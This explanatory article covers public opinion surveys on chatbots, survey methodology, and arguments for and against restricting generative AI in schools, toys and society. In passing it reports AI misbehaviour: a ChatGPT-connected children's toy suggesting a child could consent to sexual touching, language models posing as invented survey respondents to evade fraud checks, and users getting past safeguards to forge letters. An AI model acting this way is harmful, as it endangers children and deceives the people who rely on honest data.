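# Public judgements of chatbot harms and the case for restricting generative AI

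## Chatbots, the complaints against them and the kinds of restriction

A chatbot is a consumer product that answers typed or spoken requests with generated text or images. It is the most familiar form of generative AI, which includes all AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot), Meta (Meta AI), xAI (Grok) and Anthropic (Claude) now offer rivals. Calls to restrict these products began almost at once, and the first bans came in December 2022. The calls have continued as use has grown, and many of the people who want restrictions use chatbots themselves.

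Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The model composes its reply piece by piece and has no store of checked facts to copy from, though many products now also search the web and use the results in their answers. This is why a chatbot can write a passable essay on nearly any subject, and why its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones.

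### How many people use chatbots

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It found that 49% ever use a chatbot and 24% use one daily, including 12% who do so several times a day and 4% who do so "almost constantly". ChatGPT is the most widely used, with 44% of adults using it, compared with 24% for Gemini and 17% for Copilot.

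In the summer of 2024 the figure for chatbots as a whole was 33%, but interviewers then asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and asked whether they had *ever used* one. The 2026 question was whether people *do* ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave it up would have counted as a user in 2024 but probably not in 2026, so the change in wording is more likely to hide growth than to exaggerate it.

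Searching for information is the most common use of chatbots, reported by 42% of all adults. Among adults with jobs, 38% use one for work. Smaller shares of all adults use chatbots for entertainment (25%), medical advice (20%), news (13%) or emotional support (10%). The survey did not list schoolwork as a use and included no one under 18, so it provides little evidence about cheating. People also encounter generative AI outside chatbots. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and this group must include some people who would say they never use a chatbot.

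Among the half of the population that does not use chatbots, 67% say they are "not too likely" or "not at all likely" to start within a year, according to the full list of questions and answers published by Pew Research Center (2026). Sixty per cent cite lack of interest as a major reason for not using them, 54% cite worry about their personal information, and 45% cite distrust of the accuracy of chatbots' answers.

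Company figures are much larger because they cover the world. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's "collective" audience at 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up by a third from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February. Google's Gemini passed one billion *monthly* users in August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*. This count includes people who use the app anywhere across Google's products. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) puts the growth over the year at 350 million. The OpenAI and Google figures can't be added together because many people use both products, and because a monthly count includes people who open an app once in four weeks, whom a weekly count mostly misses.

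### Four complaints that surveys often merge

People often object to chatbots because students use them to cheat and because chatbots spread false information. Each objection combines two complaints, either of which can hold without the other.

Cheating, in the strict sense, means handing in chatbot work as one's own where the rules forbid it. The same paragraph can therefore be honest work in one classroom and cheating in another, and it stops being cheating if the school decides to permit chatbots. Surveys often don't define cheating, so a student who asked ChatGPT for an outline but wrote the essay alone has to guess whether the question covers that.

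The worry about lost learning is that a student who receives an essay without having written it misses the practice the essay was for. This can happen even with the teacher's full permission, and a student can cheat without losing any learning, for instance on a routine exercise in something the student already knows well. Evidence that many students break the rules is therefore weak evidence about how much they learn, and a survey question about "students using AI to do their work" doesn't separate worries about cheating from worries about lost learning.

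False information divides in a similar way. A chatbot sometimes invents a court case, gets the dose of a medicine wrong or otherwise presents a false statement as fact without anyone intending to deceive. This is usually called hallucination. The first person it harms is generally the one who asked, and the one in five American adults who take medical advice from chatbots are directly exposed.

Fakes are false content that someone deliberately makes with generative AI, so they can cause harm even when the program works properly. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary election. The victims of a fake have usually never used the tool, so they cannot protect themselves by giving it up.

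The distinction matters for remedies because better technology affects the two problems differently. A chatbot that never made mistakes would not hallucinate, but it would still draft a convincing forged letter for a user who got past its safeguards. Researchers use *misinformation* for false content that circulates, whatever the motive, and *disinformation* for the part that someone spreads to deceive. A hallucination can become misinformation when a user believes it and passes it on. So when a pollster asks about "AI and misinformation", some respondents may think of a made-up footnote and others of a forged video of a candidate.

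Besides cheating and false information, people worry about job losses, the misuse of personal data, the safety of children who confide in chatbots, fabricated sexual images of real women and girls, and the possibility that humans lose control of very capable AI systems.

### Restrictions from mildest to strictest

A restriction is any rule that limits who may use a chatbot, where, or for what, and a ban is the strictest kind. Proposals range from requiring a notice in the corner of a video to ending the technology altogether. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they restrict and how many people they affect.

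| Kind of restriction | What it changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | People may go on making the content, but must disclose that AI produced it | China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 |
| Limits on certain uses | One use becomes illegal and the rest stay open | Illinois passed a law in August 2025 against providing therapy by AI |
| School rules | A teacher, school or district decides what students may do | A school forbids chatbots in graded essays and allows them for practice |
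| Age limits | Children lose access and adults keep it | Character.ai, a service for talking with invented characters, closed its open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025 |
| Blocking one product | A named chatbot becomes unavailable in a place, while its rivals remain | Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023 |
| Slowing development | Present products stay, but stronger ones arrive later | The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked AI laboratories in March 2023 to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
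| Removing the technology | Nobody may offer or run a chatbot | A general prohibition, for adults as well as children |

The order of the table is debatable in places. Slowing development takes nothing from people who are content with today's chatbots, so by that measure it is milder than an age limit. It is near the bottom because it would affect every future user in every participating country. School rules also vary in strictness, from a line in a syllabus to a block on a whole district's network.

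Companies also restrict their own chatbots. In February 2024 Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as Nazi soldiers of several races. Google didn't restore the feature until late August. Stricter restrictions are also harder to enforce. A government can order a company to close a website to its citizens, but some developers publish models that anyone can download, and copies on private computers keep working after the website is closed.

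"Do you support stricter rules on AI?" is therefore a poor question for finding out what people want, because someone who wants labels on videos and someone who wants ChatGPT abolished can both answer yes. Different restrictions also address different complaints. A label may warn viewers about a fake, if the fake's maker obeys the law, but it does not correct a hallucination. A school rule against handing in essays written by a chatbot does not restrict how students use chatbots for themselves outside school.

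### What a survey can establish

Much of the evidence on how the public judges chatbots comes from surveys. A survey is representative if its respondents resemble the population closely enough to stand in for it. The most dependable way to achieve this is to choose people at random and allow only those invited to take part. In an opt-in survey, people volunteer, often for small payments, and the polling firm then selects or weights them to match the population in characteristics such as age and education. Firms commonly describe the results of both methods as representative.

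*Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pew Research Center uses random selection to recruit a standing survey panel. Pew draws a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's address list, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and posts each household a letter with some money in it. Only the adult with the next birthday may join, so the household can't put forward its most willing member. For the February 2026 survey, the researchers sampled 5,854 panel members, of whom 5,119 answered, most of them online and 189 by telephone.

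The response rate was 87%, but it falls to 3% once the researchers count everyone who ignored the original letter or later dropped out of the panel. They correct for this by weighting the answers. If young men, for example, are scarcer among the respondents than in the population, each young man's answers count for more. Weighting can correct only for differences that the researchers measure. If people who ignore pollsters' letters are also warier of chatbots than others of their age and education, then 49% is too high, and the researchers cannot detect the error from their data.

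A margin of error deals with a narrower problem, the luck of the draw. Suppose that researchers repeated a survey many times, with a new random sample of the same size each time. About 95 in 100 of the results would fall within the margin of the figure they would get by putting the same question to everybody in the same way. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the margin is

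1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* at one half and *n* at 5,119, the simple margin of error is 1.4 percentage points. Gottfried and colleagues report 1.6, because weighting reduces precision somewhat. The share of adults who use chatbots could easily be between 47.4% and 50.6%, so the survey data are not precise enough to show whether users are a majority. Smaller groups have wider margins, and halving a margin takes four times as many people. The question about Gemini went to only half the sample, which raises the simple margin to 1.9 points.

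The margin of error does not account for people who refuse to answer, answer dishonestly or understand a question differently from others. People understand even the word "AI" differently, so a poll about "AI" only partly measures opinions about chatbots. When Pew Research Center asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% of adults named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction and 7% images and videos.

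Opt-in polls often report a margin of error too. UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion's *Survey of American Adults Methodology Statement* (2026) gives a margin of 4.05 points for 1,000 adults from online panels, whom the polling firm YouGov matched to the population on gender, age, race and education. The figure is meaningful only if volunteers answer as other people with the same characteristics would.

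Sometimes they do not, even when the sample is large. YouGov polled adults in England and Wales about churchgoing in 2018 and again in 2024. Lamb's *No miraculous rebirth of UK churchgoing, polling firm admits* gives the sample sizes as 19,101 and 13,146. The share who went to church at least monthly appeared to rise from 8% to 12%. By the formula above, the margin on the later figure is about 0.6 points, so chance could hardly explain the rise. But in March 2026 YouGov acknowledged that the 2024 data contained fraudulent responses, enough to shift the main result by a few points, and the Bible Society, which had commissioned the work, withdrew its report. In Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, YouGov explains that fraud does most damage in hard-to-reach groups, since they contain fewer genuine respondents to outweigh it. The British Social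 Attitudes survey, which uses random samples, had found a slight fall in churchgoing over the same years.

Lumley (2026), in *Dangers of opt-in surveys*, explains how this can happen. The small fraction of people who look for surveys to earn money are very unlike everyone else, but across a whole country there are still a great many of them. Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, grants that truly random samples can no longer be obtained, that YouGov's opt-in approach has historically been competitive, and that the church poll is a single case.

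The weakness is most troublesome in surveys of young people, who are also the heaviest users of chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* describes an earlier test in which 12% of young opt-in respondents said they were licensed to pilot a nuclear submarine, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over. Young people in opt-in samples are also much more likely to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the truth. An opt-in poll that asks students whether they have cheated with ChatGPT, or whether they would support a ban on it, may therefore collect many yeses from people who did not read the question. Some respondents may even be language models. The political scientist Sean Westwood has shown that these models can complete opt-in surveys under several invented identities and evade polling firms' fraud checks.

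## The arguments for and against restricting chatbots

However well a pollster chooses the sample, a survey can show only how many people want chatbots restricted. Whether a government or a school should restrict them depends on an argument, and campaigners seldom write theirs out in full. Most versions rely on some or all of four premises:

1. Chatbots do real and large harm.
2. The harm outweighs the benefits.
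3. A restriction would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.
4. The public wants the restriction, and this is itself a reason to adopt it.

The first three premises form an argument from consequences, which could succeed even if nobody had an opinion about chatbots. The fourth can be an argument on its own. For example, town councils limit fireworks partly because residents want them to, usually without calculating whether the noise outweighs the enjoyment.

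### Evidence that could test each premise

To test whether chatbots do large harm, researchers need to compare what happens with them to what would have happened without them, since students copied essays and newspapers printed errors before 2022. Experiments that give a chatbot to some students and not others can measure lost learning. Researchers can measure hallucination by checking answers against known facts, and can track cheating by asking students the same questions each year. Polls about how worried people are don't test whether chatbots do large harm, because they measure people's beliefs about it.

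Weighing harm against benefit requires a common scale. Economists often use money, such as the smallest payment people would accept to give up a product. The number of users is not enough to show that a product benefits them, because people may use it only because others do, and prefer that nobody had it. Economists call this situation a product trap.

The best evidence on whether a restriction works comes from places that have tried one. Italy's month without ChatGPT in spring 2023 is useful because the ban began suddenly and neighbouring countries had none. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe, and found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. The version that replaced this paper, *The Heterogeneous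 Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that for a short time less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Shares of the Italian firms most exposed to the technology returned 8.7% less than similar European shares during the ban, according to WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023). That figure reflects investors' expectations, and the firms may have lost much less in actual business. Both lines of research measure the ban's economic effects. Showing that a ban works also requires evidence that it reduces cheating, false information or some other harm.

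A poll can show whether the public wants a restriction, but whether that is a reason to impose one is a moral question that a poll can't settle. Evidence about how firm and well informed the public's view is remains relevant to it.

The second premise matters less than people on both sides tend to assume. Suppose that chatbots do harm worth *H* and good worth *B*, that a restriction removes a share *h* of the harm and a share *b* of the good, and that enforcing it costs *C*. The restriction is worth having when

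*hH* > *bB* + *C*.

A person can consistently think that chatbots do more good than harm and support strict limits, or think the opposite and oppose a ban. If, to use invented numbers, the good is 100 and the harm is 60, an age limit that removed half the harm and a tenth of the good, at a cost of 5, would leave society better off by 15. If the good is 60 and the harm is 100, a ban that cheats and forgers mostly evaded, and honest users mostly obeyed, might remove a fifth of the harm and four fifths of the good. Society would then lose 28, plus the cost of enforcement.

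### The case for restriction

Many of the organised demands of 2025 and 2026 concern children, especially in schools. In CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026), Jeff Freitas, president of the California Federation of Teachers, argues for one such demand. The union wants Governor Gavin Newsom to ban AI in the state's classrooms until legislators pass a law that gives teachers a say and proper training, forbids schools to replace them with AI, and protects everyone's privacy. Freitas writes that students daily meet technology "that could affect how their brains work" and that they "deserve better than to be AI's lab rats". He describes a possible effect, which is a better reason for a pause than for a permanent ban.

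The Massachusetts Teachers Association, a union of 117,000 educators, wants the state to bar AI from its public schools and colleges until people "fully understand its risks and dangers". Its campaign toolkit, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026), calls for a moratorium on all generative AI products that pupils use directly, from preschool through high school. Taken literally, the condition of full understanding could make the moratorium permanent, because nobody fully understands the risks of any teaching method. Freitas's version has a clearer end, but that end depends on legislators.

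In New York City the demand came from parents as well as teachers. At an April rally for a two-year pause, campaigners cited risks to privacy and critical thinking (Touré, 2026, *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools*). Leonie Haimson's petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, also cites risks to creativity and the environment. In June, 29 of the city's 51 council members signed a letter asking for an immediate pause. They complained that the education department's draft guidance did not address the potential risks (Fordham, 2026, *NYC council members urge pause on AI rollout in schools*), and referred to a "risk to student learning and mental health" (News Times, 2026, *Majority of New York City Council members urge Mayor Mamdani to pause*). In September the mayor announced a one-year moratorium covering nearly 600,000 pupils, about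 two thirds of the city's total (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*).

These campaigners don't put cheating among their main reasons. They focus on lost learning and on privacy, which has little to do with either of the two common complaints. The Massachusetts union's two-page campaign summary mentions neither cheating nor false information. It does mention job security, and a local union's worksheet in the same toolkit lists the loss of union work among the dangers. The unions therefore have their own interest in the outcome. That is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, though it doesn't make the unions' claims about learning false.

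*An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025) lists "mass production of misinformation" among the harms of generative AI, along with exploited labour, pirated creative work and carbon emissions. Its first signatories are Melanie Dusseau of the University of Findlay in Ohio and Miriam Reynoldson of RMIT University in Melbourne, and it had 1,061 verified signatures by late November 2025. The signatories also write that there is "insufficient evidence" that students learn more by using generative AI. They make eight pledges, including not to use generative AI to mark students' work or design courses, and ask their institutions to respect their right to keep them. They don't ask for a ban, so colleagues who disagree could carry on as before. Dutch academics took a similar position in June 2025 in *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025),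 which opposes "uncritical use" and asks universities to reconsider their financial ties with AI companies.

*Refusing Educational Technology* (Shah and colleagues, 2026) supports this position with a theory that people in education are optimistic about new technology by default, even when they criticise its effects on inequality, and that few of them see refusal as legitimate. The paper argues that the most rational attitude is "robust caution with a readiness to refuse", because an unproven technology can do harm on a large scale.

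Campaigners against chatbot toys take the same reasoning further. In November 2026 the American children's organisation Fairplay published a letter in which more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys until somebody has shown that they are safe (Verghese, 2026, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*). Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, quotes the letter's central claim that "the precautionary principle applies." It also describes a plush bunny, on sale for children of three and over, that connected to ChatGPT, although OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13. When a British campaign group tested the bunny, it suggested that a child could consent to sexual touching. Amazon removed the bunny, but the group says it was back after 48 hours under a different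 seller, and Amazon then removed that listing too. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that 52 members of Britain's two houses of Parliament have called for the government to take chatbot toys off sale until their makers prove them safe.

The precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. Ordinarily, someone who wants a product banned must show that it does harm. Under the principle, a serious and plausible risk is enough, and the seller must then show that the product is safe. The usual objection is that precaution can also do harm. For example, keeping a chatbot off the market harms anyone it would have persuaded to see a doctor in time, though no one will ever identify the victims. How much this objection matters depends on what people would lose. A mistaken ban on chatbot toys would do little harm, because a child who can't have a talking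 bunny can have an ordinary one. But an adult may have no good substitute for a chatbot they use every day for work, so the principle is much weaker there.

### The case for keeping chatbots open

Opponents of bans can accept that some of the harm is real. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, grants that child suicides, violent shootings and the radicalisation of young people "establish a clear need for effective chatbot regulations". Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, so this side has interests too. The disagreement is mainly about remedies. Ambrose argues that legislators are reusing social media rules, such as age checks and bans for all minors, which deprive children of a useful tool without addressing chatbots' particular risks.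 By August 2026 there were nearly 100 state bills on chatbots, and Ambrose expects a patchwork of state laws that would be hard for companies to follow and would protect children poorly.

Ambrose proposes a "child flag" as one alternative. A parent setting up a phone or computer could mark the account as a child's, and the operating system would pass that signal to apps and websites. Those with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag and block the child from that material. Parents would set the flag once per device, and adults would not have to prove their age. Ambrose also favours parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide, and clear standards for AI that offers licensed professional services. The flag is voluntary, so it would not protect a child whose parents never switched it on, or one who borrowed somebody else's phone. Ambrose does not accept every mild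 rule, and lists warning labels, time limits and content restrictions among the mistakes to avoid.

One argument against restricting chatbots is that they give explanations and advice at any hour to people who may have no tutor, lawyer or doctor to ask. Many adults choose to consult them, which is some evidence that people find the answers useful, though it doesn't show that the answers are right. The people with the fewest alternatives would probably lose most from a ban, because richer people could still pay a professional.

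Restrictions on adults also face an argument from liberty. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel adults only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. On this view, a government may warn adults about hallucinations but should not forbid them to take the risk. The argument does not cover a forged video of a candidate, because its victims did not agree to the risk. Mill also excluded children from the principle, which helps explain why campaigners have concentrated on schools and toys.

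People can also evade a ban by using tools that hide their location. Kreitmeir and Raschky found, in the earlier version of their paper, that use of such tools rose in Italy during the ban. Those who evade a ban may include many of the people legislators most wanted to stop, while users who obey it lose the product. Finally, strict rules can entrench the largest companies. Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) warned that public alarm could produce bad laws, including rules that only companies of OpenAI's size could afford to obey.

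### What economists expected of a ban

In *AI, Innovation and Society*, the Clark Center for Global Markets, which regularly polls leading economists, asked its European panel whether countries would experience "a measurably negative impact on national innovation" if they could impose a technologically effective ban on ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The Clark Center gives no date for the poll, but its subject and its place in the list of the panel's surveys suggest 2023. The answers therefore reflect what economists expected of the early chatbots, and they might answer differently today.

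Of the 40 economists who replied, 7 strongly agreed, 24 agreed, 7 were uncertain, 1 disagreed and 1 had no opinion. Another 10 panel members did not answer. The Clark Center also weights each answer by the confidence score the economist gave it, which raises the share in agreement from 78% to 87% because the uncertain economists mostly had little confidence in their answers. Karl Whelan of University College Dublin, who disagreed, commented that economists lack good models of what determines productivity. Olivier Blanchard agreed with the statement but said its premise was wrong because no ban on AI could be effective.

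This agreement weakens the case for a ban less than it appears to. The Clark Center's *European Economic Experts Panel* explains that "measurable" means only that the direction of an effect is clear, and that experts may differ about whether it is substantial. An economist could therefore agree while expecting a small loss. The statement also left out what a ban might prevent. Of the 40 economists, 35 agreed with a second statement, that advances in AI were likely to create "deep challenges for society", including disinformation and crime, that would be difficult to contain. Four were uncertain and none disagreed. Twenty-eight economists agreed with both statements, but the poll included no question on whether they thought the loss from a ban or the challenges from AI would be worse.

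### When the majority may be mistaken

Should a government ban chatbots if most people in the country want a ban, but many of them want it because of a false belief, such as that nearly every student cheats with one?

The democratic argument is that a government should generally follow the public's judgement on restricting chatbots. Citizens have to live under the rules, each has an equal claim to a say in them, and a government that follows the public only when experts agree is really following the experts. If the government leaves chatbots alone, companies decide how far they spread. US education unions made this complaint about Google in November 2026. According to Education International's *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026), the company reportedly planned to make schools adopt its AI tools if they wanted to keep its search and education services,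 which the unions said undermined democratic decision-making. The Massachusetts union wants "educators, students, families and communities", rather than technology companies, to shape education. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026), Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, similarly objects that development of the most powerful AI systems continues without "the public's consent". She wants a pause on systems that could cause a catastrophe, but expects AI to do good in education and medicine.

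Some defenders of majority rule add that majorities are often right. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 when this holds. If each voter independently has a 55% chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. But if each voter has a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, and a larger electorate does worse. The result also depends on voters judging independently, so if millions of people have formed their view of chatbots from the same few alarming stories, their votes contain much less information than the same number of independent votes would.

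The reply to the democratic answer is that informed preferences should count for more. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people express from those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, and thought policy should serve the latter. A parent who wants a ban to stop cheating, for example, cares about honest schoolwork. If the ban would not reduce cheating, imposing it would fail to serve that concern.

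Basing decisions about chatbots on what an informed public would want is risky, because somebody has to decide what that is. Officials and companies can dismiss any unwelcome majority as ignorant, and the people who know most about chatbots often earn their living from them. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls avoid part of the problem by letting citizens inform themselves. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts from opposing sides, and then repeat the survey. The participants draw their own conclusions, although the organisers still choose the material.

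Separating people's factual beliefs from their values reduces the conflict between the two positions. A mother who wants a person to read her daughter's essays is expressing a value that statistics about chatbots can't refute, and a government has good reason to give her wish weight as it stands. If support for a ban depends on a factual belief that proves false, the government should publish the correct figure and see whether the support lasts before it acts. It can also defer more readily to the public on a narrow, easily reversed restriction, such as a one-year rule for schools, than on a general ban on a product that half of adults use.

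Sometimes the public has no majority view to follow. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey in which between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about the merits of AI. With so many people undecided, the wording of a question or a month of bad news could determine which side appears to be ahead.

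Elections offer one way to turn such opinions into decisions. Chronis (2026) reports in *Parent group pushes for tighter AI limits in Chicago schools* that a parents' group has asked school board candidates to support stricter limits on AI. During New York City's one-year moratorium, a coalition of students, teachers, parent leaders, elected officials, campaigners, unions and experts will assess the moratorium's effects, along with those of small trials in high schools, and publish recommendations, according to the New York City Mayor's Office. This should produce a better-informed decision than a poll would. But several of these groups campaigned for the moratorium, so the coalition's conclusions will not show what a random sample of New Yorkers would have decided after hearing the same evidence.

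## Opinion surveys on harm and benefit

Surveys with random samples agree that more Americans think badly of AI than well of it. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. Respondents rated AI's risks and benefits to society separately, and 57% rated the risks high or very high, while 25% rated the benefits that way.

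Adults rated risks and benefits separately, and 15% rated both as high. Most people who see high benefits therefore also see high risks, and only about one adult in ten sees high benefits without high risks. The 57% who rated the risks as high do not necessarily all think AI does more harm than good, since someone can consider the risks serious but worth taking.

Pew also asked people to explain their ratings in their own words. Among the 57% who saw high risks, 27% wrote about the loss of human skills and connections, saying, for example, that AI makes people lazy or less able to think critically. Another 18% mentioned damage to accurate information, 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses. As shares of all adults, these figures come to about 15%, 10%, 10% and 6%.

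Cheating is not one of these themes. The closest is lost learning, as in the answer of a teacher in her forties who wanted children to develop curiosity and problem-solving with their own brains. Answers about false information fall under two themes. One about how hard it is to tell what is real counted as damage to accurate information, and one about criminals faking a person's voice counted as malicious use.

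In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of the 5,119 respondents expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one. 31% expected positive and negative effects to be equal, and 13% were not sure.

### What a middle answer does to the result

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026, all with random samples. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every survey, but the margin varied widely, partly because only some pollsters offered a middle answer.

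Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited, with a middle answer available. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the results for June 2026. By contrast, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, asked only whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll in which nearly everyone chose one side or the other.

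In a British survey from June 2026, the Office for National Statistics, the government's statistical agency, asked 3,510 people aged 16 and over whether AI brings more risks or more benefits, and let them answer that the two are equal. The polling firm Deltapoll asked 2,055 adults a similar question in another British survey from the same month. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports the Deltapoll results.

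| Survey | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, US, June | Growing use of AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% equally concerned and excited |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US, February | Impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% equal, 13% not sure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US, March | Their own day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | 11% no opinion |
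| ABC News, US, October | Society | 57% | 42% | About 1% |
| Office for National Statistics, Britain, June | Risks against benefits | 38% | 13% | 43% equal, 5% don't know |
| King's College London, UK, June | Risks against benefits | 52% | 34% | About 14% |

Pessimists outnumber optimists by three to one in the official British survey and by about three to two in the King's survey, but they are a majority only in the King's survey. The most likely reason is that the official survey let people with mixed feelings say so, while the King's survey mostly made them pick a side. A campaigner can therefore find a poll showing that *most* people think AI does more harm than good, but that result depends on the form of the question. In all six surveys, more people expect harm than expect good.

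None of these questions is about chatbots alone. The Office for National Statistics defined AI for its respondents to include voice assistants, facial recognition, self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis tools, and gave ChatGPT as one of several examples.

### Trends since 2022, and other countries

The share of US adults more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share more excited than concerned fell from 15% in 2022 to 9% in 2026. Answers to Quinnipiac's two-way question shifted later, with the share expecting more harm than good in their daily lives rising from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second poll with almost the same title, found 53% in September, so the rise seems to have stopped.

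British opinion also soured later than American opinion. According to the Office for National Statistics, 26% of adults saw more risks than benefits in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024, but 38% did in June 2026. "Don't know" answers fell from 12% to 5%. A second question asked whether AI will benefit the respondent personally. Agreement barely moved, from 38% to 36%, while neutral answers fell from 47% to 37% and disagreement rose from 14% to 27%. People who had no view in 2023 seem to have been forming one, usually unfavourable. The agency changed its definition of AI slightly over the period, but hardly enough to explain changes of this size.

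The King's figures support the same conclusion, but less strongly. The share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52%. Chance alone can produce a difference of about three points between two random samples of about 2,000 people, so the four-point rise is only slightly larger than chance would usually explain.

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. When Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in spring 2025 whether they were more concerned or excited about AI, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Concern was highest in Italy and the United States, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. The median share of people who were more concerned was about twice the share who were more excited, compared with five times in the United States.

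Ipsos, a French polling company, found that opinion of AI improved between 2022 and 2024. The share of people across 26 countries who agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% to 55%, with increases of ten points in both Germany and France. In 2024, agreement ranged from 83% in China to 36% in the Netherlands. The highest figures are probably inflated, because Ipsos relies on online panels, which in poorer countries include too many educated city-dwellers. The question also concerns products and services rather than AI in general. Agreement rose by four points even in the United States, where Pew found no fall in concern after 2022, so people may have been warming to the products while still worrying about where AI is heading.

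Research on public attitudes to AI is unevenly spread across countries. Of the 251 publications reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), 28% covered the United States, compared with 8% for China and 6% for India.

### Judging AI for society and for oneself

In the February 2026 survey, 31% of Americans expected AI to have a negative impact on them personally and 23% expected a positive one. That gap of 8 points compares with 24 points on the question about society. Several other pairs of questions show the same pattern.

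| What people judged | Effect on society or people in general | Effect on themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact over 20 years (Gottfried and colleagues) | 40% negative, 16% positive | 31% negative, 23% positive |
| Whether AI is good or bad (ABC News) | 57% bad, 42% good | 49% bad, 50% good |
| Creativity (Kennedy and colleagues; Gottfried and colleagues) | 53% worse, 16% better | 11% hurt, 21% helped |
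| Relationships (the same two surveys) | 50% worse, 5% better | 7% hurt, 6% helped |
| Jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 70% expect fewer jobs | 30% of workers fear for their own |

The rows on creativity and relationships exaggerate the contrast. Their middle column comes from a 2025 question about how AI will affect people's abilities, and their last column comes from a 2026 question about how chatbots affect the respondent now. Half of adults don't use chatbots, so they couldn't report being helped or hurt. Among users, about 14% say chatbots hurt their relationships, which is still far below the 50% in the middle column.

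In some cases, people can be right both that AI harms society and that it does not harm them. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be correct, and so would nine in ten workers who expected to keep theirs. Other harms fall mainly on people who did not choose to use the product. An applicant who uses ChatGPT to polish a cover letter gains a little, but an employer reading five hundred equally polished letters can no longer tell who writes well. Each applicant could honestly report that chatbots are good for them and bad for hiring.

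In a British survey that Euronews (2026) reported in May, two thirds of the public thought the gains from AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and corporations, and 7% thought they would be shared fairly. Yet 43% intended to keep using AI, while 26% did not. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* likewise describes people who have had good experiences with AI but still worry about what it will do to society.

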